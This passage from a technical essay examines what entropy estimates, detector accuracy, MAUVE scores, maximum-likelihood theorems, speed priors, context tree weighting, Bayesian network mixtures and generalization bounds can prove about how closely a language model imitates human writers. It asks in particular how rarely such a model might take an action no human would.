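Estimates also depend on how researchers treat careless participants. Lavreniuk, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Entropy of Ukrainian*, ran Shannon's guessing experiment with 184 volunteers and obtained an upper bound of 1.20 bits per character after discarding the worst 65% of sessions. The bound was 1.83 when they kept every session and 0.33 when they discarded 90%. The best language models had a loss of about 0.7 on the same sentences, well below 1.20, so people's guesses no longer give the tightest upper bound.

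Better models lower the upper bound on the entropy of English, but how far the bound remains above the true entropy is unknown. In *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025), Scheibner, Smith and Bialek measured how loss changes with the amount of preceding text. On ordinary web pages, it was still falling at about 10,000 characters, with no sign of a plateau. They consider it possible that the entropy per character eventually approaches zero.

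They also compared each model's loss with its uncertainty (the entropy of its predictions). The two agreed closely for three of the four models in long contexts. Scheibner and colleagues point out that such agreement can have explanations other than a small divergence. For the fixed-desk clerks, an imitator that predicts 0.5 for every form has an uncertainty and a loss of 1 bit each, but the whole loss is divergence from the individual clerk.

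Another approach is to predict how far the loss would fall if developers could train an unlimited network on unlimited data. In 2022 DeepMind fitted a formula for the loss to the training runs behind its Chinchilla model. The formula adds a term that shrinks as the network grows and a term that shrinks as the data grow to a fixed floor, which is the predicted loss when both are unlimited. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published figure and fitted the formula again. The original floor was 1.69 nats per token and theirs was 1.82, a difference of 0.18 bits per token. The optimizer in the original analysis had stopped too early.

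For a network the size of Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and about 1.4 trillion training tokens, the refitted formula predicts a loss 0.23 bits per token above the floor, and the original formula predicts 0.33. The floor cannot be below the entropy of the text, so if either extrapolation is right, Chinchilla's divergence from its human writers is at least 0.2 bits per token. The fit does not give an upper limit on this divergence.

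Comparing two models has the same limitation. On the Ukrainian sentences, Google's open Gemma-3 model with one billion parameters had a loss of 0.980 bits per character, and the one with 27 billion had a loss of 0.717. The smaller model's divergence from the writers is therefore at least 0.26 bits per character, but the larger model's could be anything from 0 to 0.717.

### What a small divergence still permits

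Suppose developers somehow learned that the divergence was only 0.01 bits per token, far less than these estimates suggest. Over a document of 1,000 tokens, that is 10 bits. Consider again an imitator that matches people exactly, except that with probability ε it commits some act no human would. It gives every human document 1 − ε times its true probability, so the divergence is

KL(human ‖ imitator) = −log₂(1 − ε).

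An imitator whose total divergence from its human demonstrators is D bits can give the forbidden act a probability ε of at most 1 − 2⁻ᴰ.

| Total divergence from human to imitator (bits) | Highest possible probability of an act no human commits |
|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 6.7% |
| 0.01 | 0.7% |
| 0.0000014 | one in a million |

A divergence of 10 bits therefore rules out almost nothing. Most of a real network's divergence probably comes from many small errors in ordinary words, but the total doesn't show how much comes from worse errors. To guarantee that the probability of a worse error is at most one in a million over 1,000 tokens, developers would have to know the imitator's loss and the demonstrators' entropy to about a billionth of a bit per token.

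### Telling human and machine text apart

Developers can avoid the entropy problem by comparing samples. Suppose a classifier receives documents that are equally likely to come from a person or a machine. The accuracy of the best possible classifier is

(1 + TV) / 2,

where TV is the total variation distance between the two sources. If an actual classifier is right 80% of the time on new documents, the distance must be at least 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, says that the KL divergence in either direction is at least 2.89 · TV² bits, which here is about 1 bit per document.

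Researchers often report a detector's AUROC instead, which is the probability that it ranks a random machine document as more machine-like than a random human one. *Decoding the AI Pen* (2024) gives a limit due to Sadasivan and colleagues:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

An AUROC of 0.95 therefore implies a distance of at least 0.68.

These are all lower bounds. A classifier that does no better than chance may just be a bad classifier. Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, write that a classifier based on limited information can detect a poor model but "cannot certify that it is good".

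They also show why human judges are not enough. An imitator that always produced the same flawless sentence would fool a judge who saw one sentence at a time. The best classifier for telling the model's sentences from human ones depends on only two numbers, a sentence's probability under the model and its probability among human writers. Developers can calculate the first. To estimate the second, Hashimoto and colleagues asked 20 people to rate how typical each sentence was. On Reddit comments, the average rating correlated closely (0.92) with the logarithm of the sentence's frequency.

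They then scored each model by twice the error rate of a classifier that used both the ratings and the model's probabilities. A score of 1 means that the classifier cannot tell the model from people, and 0 means that it always can. On news summaries, making the model favour its most likely words raised the score based on human ratings alone from 0.58 to 0.92, but lowered the combined score from 0.53 to 0.26 because the model no longer produced much of what people write. The best combined score was 0.86, for single sentences of news text. That corresponds to a distance of at least 0.14, apart from sampling error, which is considerable with only 100 human and 100 machine sentences.

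With enough samples, any difference becomes detectable. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) proves that the distance between collections of n human and n machine documents approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows, if the distance for a single document is above zero. But smaller differences take more documents to detect. If a machine behaves exactly like people except in one document in a million, a detector needs about three million documents to have a 95% chance of seeing even one exception.

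The same arithmetic limits direct testing. If an accident has probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. A thousand trials without an accident therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that the accident rate is below about 0.3%. To lower that limit to one in a million, testers need three million accident-free trials under the conditions in which people will use the system, and the result still doesn't bound the accident rate on inputs that an adversary chooses.

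A developer can calculate the probability a model assigns to any particular document without running such trials. But a harmful act usually corresponds to a huge number of possible documents, so adding up their probabilities is impractical.

### Scores based on samples

MAUVE, a family of scores that compares samples of human and machine text, takes account of two kinds of error: the machine may write what people would not, and it may fail to write what they would. Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models*, explain the calculation. Let P be the human distribution and Q the machine's. For each λ between 0 and 1, blend the two into

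R = λP + (1 − λ)Q,

then measure the KL divergence from P to R and from Q to R. Varying λ traces a curve, and the standard score is the area under a rescaled version of it. The score is 1 if the two distributions are identical and falls towards 0 as they separate.

Comparing each distribution with a blend of the two keeps the divergences finite, because the blend gives positive probability to everything either source can produce. By contrast, Pillutla and colleagues cite a proof that estimating the KL divergence directly from samples has infinite worst-case error, even when there are only finitely many possible outcomes.

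Documents rarely repeat, so the method uses a language model to turn each one into a list of numbers, groups similar lists into k clusters, and compares how often human and machine documents fall into each cluster. With n samples from each source, the sampling error is of order √(k/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, and clustering adds an error of order 1/k if the clusters are chosen well. The two errors balance when k is about the cube root of n. For 10,000 samples from each source, that means about 22 clusters and errors of roughly 0.05 each, ignoring constants.

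An act with a probability of one in a million changes the underlying divergences by about a millionth of a bit, which is too little to detect with an error of that size. It may also fall into the same cluster as harmless documents. Merging documents into clusters can only hide differences, so before sampling error the score makes the machine look at least as human as it is. Pillutla and colleagues found that the scores agree with human judgements of quality and correctly rank models by size, which makes them useful for comparing models.

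### What maximum likelihood guarantees

For an upper bound, developers need a theorem about how the imitator was trained. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove one for imitators chosen by maximum likelihood. The learner has a finite class of N possible policies, which must contain the demonstrator's, and n independent records of the demonstrator acting from start to finish. It picks the policy with the lowest total log loss. With probability at least 1 − δ,

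squared Hellinger distance ≤ 2 · ln(N/δ) / n.

The squared Hellinger distance between two policies is the sum, over all possible complete records, of the squared difference between the square roots of the probabilities the two policies give to that record. Foster and colleagues use it because, unlike KL divergence, it stays finite even if the fitted policy gives zero probability to something the demonstrator occasionally does.

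This bound is useful for safety because it limits how likely the imitator is to do something the demonstrator would rarely or never do. If the demonstrator would never commit some act, each record containing it adds the imitator's probability of that record to the squared Hellinger distance, so the imitator's total probability of the act is at most that squared distance. If the demonstrator would commit the act with a small probability p, the square root of the imitator's probability is at most √p plus the Hellinger distance. For example, if p and the squared distance are both one in a million, the imitator's probability is at most four in a million.

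For a class of 2²⁰ policies and δ = 1%, a million records bring the bound on the probability of a forbidden act to about 37 in a million. Lowering it to one in a million takes 37 million records. The bound grows with ln N, much like the exact mixture's bound of ln(1/w), which equals ln N when N hypotheses have equal weights of 1/N. The imitator's bound also does not worsen as records get longer. In the experiments, a simulated walking robot and an Atari player did no worse relative to their demonstrators when episodes were longer, while results for language generation were less clear.

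If the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, the imitator's shortfall in expected reward shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If the demonstrator acts randomly, the shortfall generally shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as much data. Foster and colleagues prove that no imitation algorithm can avoid this slower rate in general. The bound on the probability that the imitator does something the demonstrator never does falls as 1/n in both cases.

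Language models are far from meeting these conditions. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters can represent up to 2 to the power of 16 billion policies, so the bound on the probability of a forbidden act falls below 1 only after about 22 billion independent documents. Theorems for infinite classes can give tighter bounds by counting policies that behave alike as one, but applying them would require calculating that count for a large transformer. Training would also have to find the policy with the lowest loss.

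The bound covers whole episodes drawn from the same conditions as the training records. Like a small approximation gap, it therefore allows a much larger error after a rare event. When many people wrote the records, the demonstrator is the whole population, so the bound gives no protection against an act that some of them commit, even if a careful operator would never commit it.

The distance also depends on realizability, meaning whether the policy class contains the demonstrator. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a class that does not, where the best policy has a squared distance of ε² from the demonstrator but maximum likelihood returns one whose squared distance is of order ε² times the number of steps. With ε² = 0.00001 and 1,000 steps, that is about 0.01. They also prove that, with every training objective that adds up a separate loss for each token, the learned policy's squared distance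 can exceed the best policy's by a factor on the order of the number of steps.

A different estimator, which compares policies in pairs over whole sequences, keeps the factor constant but takes too much computation to use. There is a proof, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm comes close to a constant factor, even for a simple class of models whose log loss is easy to minimize. More computation can still reduce the factor. With two possible tokens, a polynomial-time algorithm can divide it by any fixed number.

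### Experiments on how human the models seem

Other researchers test whether models pass for people or predict what people do. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had each judge hold two five-minute text conversations at once, one with a person and one with a machine, and then decide which was the person. Judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5, prompted to adopt a particular persona, 73% of the time, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

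A score of 73% is evidence that the machine differs from the other participants, because judges would choose a perfect imitator of them half the time. Reversing the judges' answers would identify the machine correctly in 73% of the pairs. If we treat each pair as two independent samples, Sadasivan's formula then gives a distance of at least 0.26. The test measures judges' choices after five minutes, which could stay the same if the machine did something terrible in one conversation in a million.

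*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes Centaur, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters fine-tuned to predict human choices in psychology experiments. The training data contained more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. On participants left out of the training data, Centaur's average loss was 0.44 nats per choice, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for specialized cognitive models.

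This measurement suits the theorems because it is a log loss on human actions. But the entropy of the choices is unknown here too, so the result gives a lower bound of 0.14 nats (0.2 bits) per choice on the original Llama's divergence and no useful upper bound on Centaur's. Bowers and colleagues criticized Centaur in 2025 for matching people's results without working as people do. In a test of short-term memory, it recalled as many as 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. A model can therefore predict choices well on average and still behave very differently from people on some tasks.

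In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used a language model to imitate particular people. They interviewed 1,052 people for about two hours each, gave the model each transcript and asked it to answer survey questions as that person would. The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart. The simulations matched a person's first answers 85% as accurately as the person's own second answers did.

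That statistic rewards always giving the person's most likely answer over giving each answer as often as the person does. Suppose someone answers yes to a question with probability 0.8 each time, independently. A perfect imitator's answer would match the person's 68% of the time, as often as two of the person's own answers match each other. A simulation that always said yes would match 80% of the time and so score higher. Survey questions also offer only a few harmless answers, so a high score does not rule out harmful behavior in a situation with dangerous options.

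### After post-training

After reinforcement learning, a model is no longer the best fit to human records, so Foster and colleagues' theorem does not apply to it. Lavreniuk and colleagues chose to measure language models before instruction tuning, the post-training that teaches a model to follow requests.

Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, measured one effect of that training. They took the first sentence of each of 256 human passages, had a model continue it, and gave the continuations to two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, which each return a probability that a person wrote the text. The table gives the averages for Llama-3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters.

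| Model | GPTZero: probability of human author | Pangram: probability of human author |
|---|---|---|
| Before instruction tuning | 96.7% | 98.8% |
| After instruction tuning | 30.3% | 17.1% |

The gaps were similar for another model, Qwen3-8B, and for passages that began with a machine-written sentence. Because a detector's output lies between 0 and 1, its average outputs on two sources cannot differ by more than the total variation distance between the sources. Pangram's results therefore imply, apart from sampling error, that the two versions of Llama have a total variation distance of at least 0.82 and a KL divergence of at least 1.9 bits per continuation.

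The high scores in the first row are much weaker evidence that the original model writes like people. Xu and colleagues think current detectors mostly respond to traces of instruction tuning. If so, they would miss most other differences between the model's writing and people's. Neither row measures how often a model does something dangerous.

Developers can measure a deployed model's KL divergence from its pretrained version by sampling answers from the deployed model and averaging the log ratio of the two models' probabilities for each answer. Measuring its divergence from the human demonstrators is much harder, because developers would need the probabilities that the demonstrators would give those same answers. Adding the measured divergence from the pretrained model to an estimate of the pretrained model's own error does not bound the divergence from the demonstrators, because KL divergence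 does not obey the triangle inequality.

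## Computable predictors that keep a proved bound

Sampling an imitator's behaviour cannot show that it will almost never do something terrible, so a developer might start instead from a predictor with a proved bound. No computable predictor can match Solomonoff's bound, because each one loses at least one bit per step on some computable sequence. But several predictors that people can run have the same kind of bound over smaller classes of hypotheses. Their usefulness for imitation depends on how much computation they need and whether their hypothesis classes still include anything like a person.

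### Programs with a time limit

Solomonoff induction gives a program the same weight whether it takes a second or a billion years to run. A speed prior gives slow programs less weight. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first one in 2002, and Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, analysed a variant that gives a sequence x the weight

S(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p) / (number of steps p takes to print x),

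where the sum runs over all programs p that print x.

The dominance argument works much as before. Suppose a 100-bit program prints the first n symbols of a sequence in n² steps. The sum includes the term 2⁻¹⁰⁰/n², so the total log loss on the sequence is at most 100 + 2 log₂ n bits. This bound is about 120 bits after a thousand symbols and 140 after a million, whereas Solomonoff's bound would stay near 100.

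Filan and colleagues prove a similar result for demonstrators who act at random, as long as a program can estimate their probabilities in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the sequence's length n. The total KL divergence D from such a demonstrator to the speed prior grows at most in proportion to log n. If a predictor that knew the demonstrator's probabilities would make L errors, the speed prior's predictor makes at most 2D + 2√(LD) more. With L = 10,000 and D = 60 nats, that is at most 1,669 more errors.

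Schmidhuber's original prior has a bound only for demonstrators who never act at random. The prior uses twice the program's length in its exponent, so each bit of program adds two bits to the bound on the loss. If a clerk tosses a coin for each form, a program needs about one bit per form to reproduce the tosses. The bound then allows about two bits of loss per form, one more than is unavoidable, so it is useless here. Filan and colleagues suspect that no better result holds.

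Both priors are computable, but computing them can take an enormous number of steps. Filan and colleagues run all programs in phases, each more than twice as long as the one before, until the remaining programs can hardly change the answer. For Schmidhuber's prior, a sequence of 100 bits may take more than 10⁶⁰ steps. For the variant with the better guarantee, a sequence of 20 bits may take over two million phases. If a program of K bits generates the sequence in polynomial time, computing Schmidhuber's prior also takes polynomial time, but the number of steps includes a factor of 2²ᴷ, which is about 10⁶⁰ when K is 100.

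No polynomial-time program can compute either prior, even approximately. If one could, a sequence chosen to differ from its prediction at every step would also take only polynomial time to generate. By the theorem, the predictor would make only about log n errors on that sequence, but it would be wrong at every step. A predictor that succeeds on every sequence a class of programs can generate therefore needs more computing power than those programs.

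Designers can avoid this problem by choosing a time limit in advance. Filan and colleagues describe a 1989 method by Vladimir Vovk that runs in polynomial time and predicts simple demonstrators whose probabilities a program can compute within a chosen limit. The method may fail on a demonstrator who needs slightly longer. Cohen and colleagues suggest a similar restriction for their cautious imitator, which becomes computable if its hypotheses are programs that run in linear time, with prior weights proportional to 2^(−program length). This restriction probably excludes few people, because a person does a limited amount of thinking per action, so the time needed to simulate them should grow roughly in proportion to the length of the record.

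Program length is a much bigger obstacle. There are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ strings of up to 100 bits, and an imitator that weighs hypotheses one by one has to run every string that is a valid program. Christiano guessed that a model of a human would need at least 10¹⁴ bits.

### Context tree weighting

Context tree weighting, which Frans Willems and colleagues published in 1995, computes an exact Bayes mixture over a huge class of hypotheses with very little computation. Each hypothesis is a tree that specifies which recent symbols affect the next one and gives a separate probability for each case. For a clerk who chooses between desks A and B for each form, the smallest tree ignores past choices and has a single probability of A. A tree with one step of memory has two probabilities of A, one for forms that follow an A and one for forms that follow a B. Larger trees can have a longer memory after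 some choices than after others.

The algorithm keeps a node for every context, meaning a run of recent choices, up to a maximum depth. Each node counts the choices that followed its context. The Krichevsky–Trofimov rule, which adds one half to each count before predicting, then gives those choices a probability Pₑ. Starting from the deepest nodes, where P equals Pₑ, the algorithm works back to the root with

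P(node) = ½ · Pₑ(node) + ½ · P(child A) · P(child B).

Suppose the maximum depth is one, the last form before the record begins went to desk A, and the clerk then chooses B, A, B, A, B, A.

| Node | Choices of A | Choices of B | Pₑ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root (all forms) | 3 | 3 | 0.0049 |
| Previous form went to A | 0 | 3 | 0.3125 |
| Previous form went to B | 3 | 0 | 0.3125 |

The root's probability is ½ × 0.0049 + ½ × 0.3125 × 0.3125 = 0.0513. The first term comes from the tree without memory and the second from the tree with one step of memory, which therefore has 95% of the posterior weight. For the next form, the tree with memory assigns B probability 0.875 and the tree without memory assigns it 0.5, so the mixture assigns it 0.857. Over the six forms, the mixture loses 4.29 bits and the better tree loses 3.36, a difference of less than one bit.

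The same recursion covers 5 trees of depth up to two, 26 of depth up to three and about 10¹⁸¹ of depth up to ten. Even at depth ten, each new symbol changes only the eleven nodes on one path. *Bayesian Context Trees* (2020) proves that the root's probability is exactly the mixture over all these trees. *Context Tree Switching* (2011) calls the method a "double mixture" because it averages over the probabilities within each tree as well as over the trees. *Context-Tree-Based Lossy Compression and Its Application to CSI Representation* (2021) notes that the total computation grows in proportion to the length of the sequence.

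The bound follows from the prior weights. Each factor of ½ in the recursion costs one bit, so a tree with L leaves costs at most 2L − 1 bits. Learning the probability at a leaf that the algorithm visits m times costs at most ½ log₂ m + 1 bits. On any sequence of n symbols, the mixture's loss therefore exceeds that of the best tree with L leaves, even one whose probabilities someone chose after seeing the data, by at most

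3L − 1 + (L/2) · log₂(n/L) bits.

For eight leaves and a million symbols, the bound is 91 bits, or less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per symbol. It compares the predictor with the best tree in the class, so it holds even if the demonstrator is outside the class.

But no tree of this kind does well at imitating people. A tree of depth 48 that reads text as bits, with eight bits per character, predicts from only the last six characters. Greater depth doesn't help, because the algorithm learns about each context separately. Suppose each form has a red or blue stamp, chosen at random, and the clerk uses desk A whenever the number of red stamps on the last 20 forms is even. A very short program can express this rule, but a tree needs 2²⁰ leaves, about a million, and loses about one bit the first time each context occurs. Human writing depends on the meaning of long passages that almost never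 recur word for word, so most contexts of useful length would be new.

Researchers have nevertheless built working agents with these mixtures. Suwandi cites a 2011 system by Joel Veness and colleagues that combined a context-tree mixture with a planner. Neural networks now compress text better, though. Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas (2026), in *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning*, report that gzip, a standard compression program, reduces a gigabyte of Wikipedia to about 323 MB, while the leading program, which uses neural networks, reduces it to about 97 MB, counting the program itself.

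### Mixtures that contain networks

A trained network gives every sequence a probability, so it can serve as a hypothesis in a Bayes mixture. Take K networks q₁, …, q_K, give each a prior weight of 1/K, and update the weights by Bayes' rule after every token. The mixture gives a sequence x the probability

ξ(x) = (1/K) · Σ qᵢ(x) ≥ qᵢ(x) / K.

Taking the negative logarithm shows that the mixture's total loss on any sequence exceeds that of the best of its K networks by at most log₂ K bits. With 16 networks, the excess is at most 4 bits over the whole sequence. This holds for any sequence length and any training method, even if an opponent chooses the sequence. Running the mixture takes 16 times as much computation as running one network.

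The guarantee depends on updating each network's weight after every token. An ordinary ensemble of 16 networks always weights them equally, so its average prediction may lose up to log₂ 16 = 4 bits more than the best network at each token, or 4,000 bits over 1,000 tokens. This worst case would arise if one network kept predicting the right token with near certainty while the other fifteen gave it almost no probability. Under Bayes' rule, those fifteen would lose nearly all their weight after the first token.

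This derivation uses no facts about people, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the mixture imitates them well. If the best network's divergence from a human writer is 100 bits over a document, the mixture's divergence can be as high as 104 bits under the bound. If all 16 networks fit the record equally well and one of them is certain to take a harmful action next, the mixture takes that action with probability 1/16.

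The cautious imitator's rule could replace the average, since exact posterior weights over 16 networks are easy to compute. If one network matched the demonstrator exactly, its prior weight would be 1/16 and the theorems would apply. No network matches a person exactly, but the rule still gives some protection as long as one safe network stays in the top set. A network certainly stays there while its posterior weight is at least α. With α = 2⁻³⁰, this holds while its total loss on the demonstrator's choices is within 26 bits of the best network's. A safe network that loses 0.1 bits more per choice than the best one exceeds that limit after 260 choices and may then drop out.

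A mixture of two predictors needs much less computation. Let b be a simple predictor with a proved bound, such as a context-tree mixture, and give it a prior weight β as a backstop for a network q:

ξ(x) = (1 − β) · q(x) + β · b(x).

Since ξ(x) is at least β · b(x), the combined loss is at most log₂(1/β) bits above the backstop's. It is also at most log₂(1/(1 − β)) bits above the network's. With β = 1%, these amounts are 6.6 bits and 0.014 bits for the whole sequence. The backstop's bound therefore holds for the combination with 6.6 bits added, so the bound of 91 bits for a tree with eight leaves becomes about 98.

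Suppose a network is given 100 tokens of strange text and loses 20 bits on each, or 2,000 in total. A backstop that gives each of 50,000 possible tokens the same probability loses 15.6 bits per token, or 1,561 in total. The combination of the two loses at most 1,568 bits.

The combination satisfies the pointwise condition ρ(x) ≥ c · ξ(x) with c = β, where ξ is now the backstop's own mixture. The η/w term that Li and Teng found for approximate predictors therefore does not arise for hypotheses in the backstop's class. But that class contains only simple sources, and a person is not one, so the guarantee only limits how much worse the combination can do than a simple source.

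A lower bound on probability does not make the imitator safe either. A backstop that gives every token a positive probability also gives every harmful continuation a positive probability. The backstop's posterior weight falls quickly on ordinary text, where the network predicts much better, but may rise in strange situations. An imitator that samples from the combination of the network and the backstop would then act more and more like the backstop.

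### What generalization bounds certify

A generalization bound limits how much worse a network's average loss can be on new data than on its training data. A compression bound uses a code for describing networks that researchers fix before they see the data. At most 2ᴸ networks have descriptions of exactly L bits. A large sample is very unlikely to make a network chosen in advance look much better than it is. If L is small compared with the number of training examples, the sample is unlikely to do this for any of the 2ᴸ networks. The code also acts as a prior that gives a network with an L-bit description a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, much as in Solomonoff induction.

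*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that such bounds depend only on the chosen hypothesis's prior weight and its performance on the data. They therefore apply to a network however it was found, including by gradient descent, without any claim that gradient descent is Bayesian. The proofs about mixtures and maximum likelihood lack this advantage.

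Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, note that modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, and that compressing a model enough to get a useful bound from so few examples would ruin it. They therefore treat each token as an example, and ask how the loss would change if that token were sampled again after the same preceding text. To compress the model, they store each parameter with only a few bits.

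Their typical case has one parameter for every 20 training tokens and 3 bits per parameter, which is 0.15 bits of description per token. The bound on the gap between true and training loss is then about 1.8 nats (2.6 bits) per token. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) instead bases its measure of complexity on the roughly 10,000 features active in the network. The table compares the results in bits per token. A bound is informative only if it is below the loss from assigning every token equal probability.

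| Bound | Network | Loss on the sample | Certified loss | Loss from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finzi and colleagues | Typical language model | 2.9 | 5.5 | 15.6 |
| *Sparse Semantic Dimension* | GPT-2 Small | 7.37 | 14.84 | 15.62 |
| *Sparse Semantic Dimension* | Gemma-2B | 6.43 | 13.60 | 17.97 |

The bound for GPT-2 Small is only slightly better than guessing. With a calibration sample of 32,000 instead of 200,000, it rises to 20.11 bits, which is uninformative.

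*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives much shorter descriptions. A student network generates candidate training data, and a teacher network trained on real data selects which samples the student learns from. Anyone with the student's starting point, the random seed and the list of selections can rebuild the trained student, so the list serves as its description. Each selection takes about as many bits as the KL divergence from the teacher to the student, which is small when the two are similar. If the divergence averaged 0.01 bits per token over two billion tokens, a network with 100 million parameters would have a description of 20 million bits, or one fifth of a bit per parameter.

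Qiu and colleagues report descriptions of about one bit per parameter for models whose size and training data are in the usual proportion, and the bits per parameter fall as models grow. With these descriptions, the same kind of bound certifies a lower loss than it would with 4 bits per parameter, even if rounding to 4 bits did not raise the loss. The certified gap also shrinks as models grow, and it will eventually vanish if the trend continues.

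These guarantees apply to large networks, but they don't guarantee imitation, because the certified loss includes the entropy of human text. Since entropy is never negative, a certified loss of 5.5 bits per token does limit the average divergence from the writers to 5.5 bits per token. Over 1,000 tokens that comes to 5,500 bits, when even a bound of 10 bits would rule out almost nothing. Closing the gap completely would show that a network does as well on new text as on its training text, but not how far either loss is above the entropy.

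The certificates also cover only altered versions of the networks. Finzi and colleagues' bound covers a copy with rounded parameters, whose predictions they mix with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary to limit the worst possible loss. The uniform part typically has a weight of about 10%, so a system that sampled from the certified mixture would choose about one token in ten uniformly at random. Qiu and colleagues' description covers the student, not the teacher. Finzi and colleagues add that their bound gives little information about whole sequences or the quality of generated text.

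The bounds for reinforcement learning extend the method to post-trained models by describing only the change from the pretrained parameters. They measure performance by a reward that a program can check, such as one for a correct answer. A high average reward on new problems of the same kind is useful to know, but it does not limit how far the model has moved from human behaviour.

### What limited computation rules out

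Every system so far that is practical to compute has either a simple class or a very small one, and results in cryptography suggest why. Suppose a demonstrator copies the output of a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a secret 128-bit key into a long sequence that no efficient test can distinguish from coin flips. A mixture over all possible keys loses at most 128 bits in total, but an efficient predictor loses about one bit per symbol throughout the sequence. If it did noticeably better, it could be used to tell the sequence from coin flips.

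Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) survey results of this kind in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*. If standard cryptographic conjectures hold, no efficient algorithm can learn every distribution that an efficient program can sample from. They also review work on time-bounded versions of Solomonoff induction, which examines when efficient prediction is possible by estimating the length of the shortest fast program for a sequence. These results do not show that imitating people is infeasible, because people's choices are not encrypted data. But if the conjectures hold, a guarantee for an efficient imitator has to assume something more specific about people than that an efficient program could describe them.

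More commonly, the demonstrator is close to the model class but not in it. Next-token training can then produce a model whose squared distance from the demonstrator is about H times that of the best model in the class, where H is the number of steps. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm gets close to a constant factor for simple models that compute each token's probability from a weighted sum of fixed features. Their proof relies on cryptographers' conjecture that no efficient algorithm can solve a problem called learning parity with noise. In this problem, each example consists of random bits and a statement, sometimes false, of whether the number of ones in a secret set of positions is even. The set is the same for every example, and the task is to find it.

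Rohatgi and colleagues hide this problem in a sequence model by spreading the information thinly over all H steps, so that each step looks almost random. If a strong form of the conjecture holds, no efficient learner can keep the factor below even a fixed power of log H for every demonstrator, including learners whose output is outside the model class.

The theorem does not rule out an improved bound with a factor such as √H, and it concerns the worst possible demonstrator, who may be nothing like a person. It also does not apply if the learner sees the demonstrator's probabilities as well as their choices. That exception is useful for copying one network into another, but not for imitating people, who cannot report the probabilities behind their choices.

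When there are only two possible tokens, learning them together in blocks about as long as the cube root of H reduces the factor to about H^(2/3), but the computing time is then exponential in roughly H^(2/3). For 1,000 steps, the factor would be about 100 instead of 1,000, and the computing time would be something like e¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴³, if we ignore constants and logarithms.

Ordinary training avoids the factor of H if the best model is close to the demonstrator in χ²-divergence. This measure is much stricter than squared Hellinger distance and can be infinite when that distance is small, because it heavily penalizes a model for giving too little probability to something the demonstrator does. *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (2026) studies the same problem using KL divergence over whole sequences, which is also stricter than Hellinger distance. It proposes a Bayesian learner over an enlarged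 set of policies, which it describes as computationally tractable. Such results help only if the model class contains a model that is close to people by the stricter measure used.

### Systems and assumptions

The table compares these systems with what the imitation proofs need, except for the fairness condition, which depends on the environment. A generalization bound would not change any entry for the pretrained network, because it bounds the average loss and proves none of the properties in the columns.

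| System | Does the class contain a human demonstrator? | Exact posterior weights? | Is the demonstrator's prior weight known? | Can it ask the demonstrator for help? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff induction | Yes, if any program describes the person | Yes, in theory | No | No | Incomputable |
| Speed prior (Filan and colleagues' variant) | Yes, if an efficient program does | To any chosen accuracy | No | No | Doubly exponential in the worst case |
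| Cautious imitator over linear-time programs | Yes, if a linear-time program does | Computable | No | Yes | Up to about 2ᴷ programs for a demonstrator of K bits |
| Context tree weighting | No | Yes | No tree matches a person | No | One path of nodes per symbol |
| Bayesian average of K networks | Only if one network matches the person exactly | Yes | 1/K in that case | No | K networks |
| Cautious imitator over K networks | Only if one network matches the person exactly | Yes | 1/K in that case | Yes | K networks and the demonstrator's time |
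| Network with a context-tree backstop | Only if the network matches the person exactly | Yes | 1 − β in that case | No | One network and one path of nodes per symbol |
| Pretrained network alone | Unknown | No | No | No | One network |
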